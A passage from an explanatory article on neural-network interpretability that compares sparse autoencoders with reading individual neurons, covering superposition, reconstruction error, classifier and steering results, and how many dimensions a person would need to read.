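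Other versions drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest entries. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) expanded Gemma's 2,304 activations into 65,536 entries. With 64 entries active for each token, the reconstructed activations captured about 86% of the variance. Expanding the inputs before selecting among them also works on tables. Billa and colleagues did this in their benchmark by applying the lasso to squares and products of the inputs.

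The argument for a longer list is that a network may represent more concepts than it has activations, which researchers call superposition. Suppose a network represents three concepts with two activations. Each concept could have its own direction: (1, 0) for A, (−0.5, 0.87) for B and (−0.5, −0.87) for C. The first activation then responds to all three concepts, so it has no single meaning. To read a concept, we multiply each activation by the matching number in that concept's direction and add the results.

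| Concepts present | Activations | Readings for A, B and C | With negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A concept present alone is read at full strength and two present together are each read at half strength, but three cancel out. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are present at once, which is why the autoencoder is trained to produce a list that is mostly zeros. Longer lists of activations have room for many more concepts because the directions overlap less. With 2,304 activations, two random directions typically overlap by only about 0.02, compared with 0.5 in the example.

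### What the longer list loses

The missing 14% of the variance matters more than it might seem. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) reports that when a language model has to continue from activations rebuilt by the best autoencoders of the time, its predictions usually become as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. That estimate relies on extrapolated scaling curves, so the exact factor is uncertain.

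Allowing more active entries reduces the error, but Balagansky and colleagues found that it also tends to make standard autoencoders less interpretable. Their version, which learns to rebuild the activations from every number of entries up to 128, largely avoided this. They measured interpretability without human readers, by having a language model describe an entry and then predict from that description which passages activate it.

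The entries can also change from one training run to the next, as gene lists did. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on different amounts of text with one trained on 500 million tokens (the full run). In one configuration, 2% of the entries from a run on 5 million tokens had a close match in the full run, as did 29% of those from a run on 50 million. But the smallest run rebuilt the activations nearly as well as the full run. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an entry corresponds to a concept the network uses.

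If the entries match such concepts, they should make good inputs for simple classifiers. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. For each task, they found the 16 or 128 entries that differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared the results with those of five ordinary methods that used the original activations.

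They then imagined a developer who tries every method and keeps whichever does best on validation data. Adding the autoencoder classifiers to the developer's options slightly lowered the average AUC on test data. Adding them didn't help with scarce data or unbalanced classes either, and a plain logistic regression did better on average when some labels were wrong. Classifiers with 128 entries did better than those with 16, so the shorter, more readable formula was again somewhat less accurate.

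The descriptions did have some value. Kantamneni and colleagues tested a classifier for the phrase "living room" on text unlike its training data. A language model ranked the classifier's eight inputs by the relevance of their descriptions, placing "mentions of living rooms" first and materials for scientific experiments last. Keeping only the top input raised the AUC by 0.024, and the same procedure raised it by 0.052 on another task.

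Autoencoders may be more useful for steering, which means adding an entry's direction to the activations to push the output toward a topic such as cake. Wang and colleagues trained 90 autoencoders on three language models and compared each one's interpretability score with how well it steered. The rank correlation was 0.30, so the more interpretable of two autoencoders would steer better about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest when only about 50 entries were active per token, and it disappeared when they looked only at the entries that steered best.

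### Reading the neurons directly

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that networks don't need this kind of untangling. Cammarata had helped find the circuit that introduced superposition in an image model, and now considers it a misreading. Almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer were readable, but 99% to 100% were easy to interpret after later improvements in architecture, with the same model size and training data.

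Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. These figures depend on how broadly a job is defined and how many weak activations are included. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could count as one job or several.

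*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates each neuron and what the neuron adds to the output. One neuron responds to a question about the password cracker John the Ripper and to one about the author of the fourth Gospel. These topics seem unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" to the output in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

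Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that a short description of a neuron predicts with 95% accuracy whether the neuron will fire on a passage. This was an easy test because the comparison was with random text. Like autoencoder entries, neurons don't replace ordinary classifiers. Shone and Dunlap report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons chosen by an AI agent or a simple similarity search generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

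Both camps may be partly right, because they often study different parts of the network. Many autoencoders, including those of Wang and colleagues, work on the residual stream, the list of activations that every layer reads and updates. The neurons are inside the layers and add to that stream. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the stream, where compression is needed more, but not in the neurons, where it would cause too much interference.

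### Total dimensions and active dimensions

Even if every neuron is readable, a person still has to know how many to read. On each pass through one model, Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neurons they tested, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% limit on added error to 23 models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

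| What a person would read | Total entries | Entries needed for one case |
|---|---|---|
| Bird concepts, trained predictor | 312 | 11 |
| Gemma-2 2B activations, one layer | 2,304 | 2,304 |
| Sparse autoencoder on that layer | 65,536 | 64 |
| Neurons in the largest Gemma 3, all layers | about 1.3 million | 286,000 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, since the last covers a whole network and each method loses a different amount of information. But they show that the number of dimensions is a poor guide to how much someone has to read. The autoencoder makes the list 28 times as long but cuts the part someone has to read for one token by a factor of 36. This helps someone who wants to understand one prediction, much as a short path through a large decision tree does. But an auditor who wants to know everything the layer can represent has to check 65,536 descriptions instead of 2,304 activations.

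The number of active entries also matters only if their descriptions are right, and the CLIP model's 14 concepts were mostly wrong. Each neuron, by contrast, may have a clear meaning, so the network could be decomposable in Lipton's sense, but reading the 286,000 neurons needed for a single token would take more than three days at one second each.

Researchers can avoid much of that reading by asking about one behavior at a time. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the neurons that cause a particular behavior and finds that this takes as few neurons as autoencoder entries. Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from its long-term goal of decomposing whole networks. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team now concentrates on work that could help safety within 18 months, such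 as finding the causes of specific unwanted behavior.
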